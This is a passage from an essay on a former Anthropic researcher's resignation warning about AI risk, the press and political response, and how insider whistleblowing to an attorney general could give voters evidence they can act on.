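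Coxon published no documents or test results, so he didn't need any of Sagar's justifications. He also didn't allege any abuse. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he worried about what companies would do as the pressure to win increased. He left after four months, before any of his equity vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but isn't evidence that he was right.

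He did get unusual support from a former colleague. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both men said that current models pose no such threat. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that some insiders believe AI poses this risk, which voters can consider when an executive sounds relaxed about it. It is much weaker evidence that those insiders are right, because people at one company hear the same arguments and may make the same mistakes.

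One reader quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* complained that Coxon had offered "zero solutions". That was a little unfair, since he called for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But voters had no basis for comparing a ban with stricter testing, or with doing nothing. A 10 percent chance would justify very costly measures that a one-in-a-million chance would not, and neither man published evidence that would let an outsider choose between the two. CBS News covered the resignation in the same article as the White House framework, but the framework was unreleased, so readers also could not find out whether the government's review looked for the danger Coxon described.

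Still, the warning may have helped change what politicians were willing to discuss. A week later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Other alarming events that summer, including the Hugging Face attack, could explain the pressure equally well. After the November elections, Lau and colleagues found that many winning candidates for state office had promised to deal with data centers and digital surveillance, which voters can see or imagine more easily than an uncontrolled model.

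A warning without evidence can lead voters to demand the evidence, but it can't replace it. Repeated warnings probably also lose force if nothing visible follows. An insider could give voters more to act on, without releasing anything dangerous, by saying that her company's published summary of a named test contradicts the internal result and that the attorney general has had the file since a certain date. Reporters could then ask the company whether the two documents match and ask the attorney general what action her office has taken. In California the law would protect the report to the attorney general but not necessarily the public statement about it. A legislature could protect that statement too, as long as it gave only the date and general subject of the report. Some of these statements would be mistaken or malicious, and a company might suffer for weeks before officials cleared it,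 so the attorney general would need a deadline for stating publicly whether the complaint had any basis.
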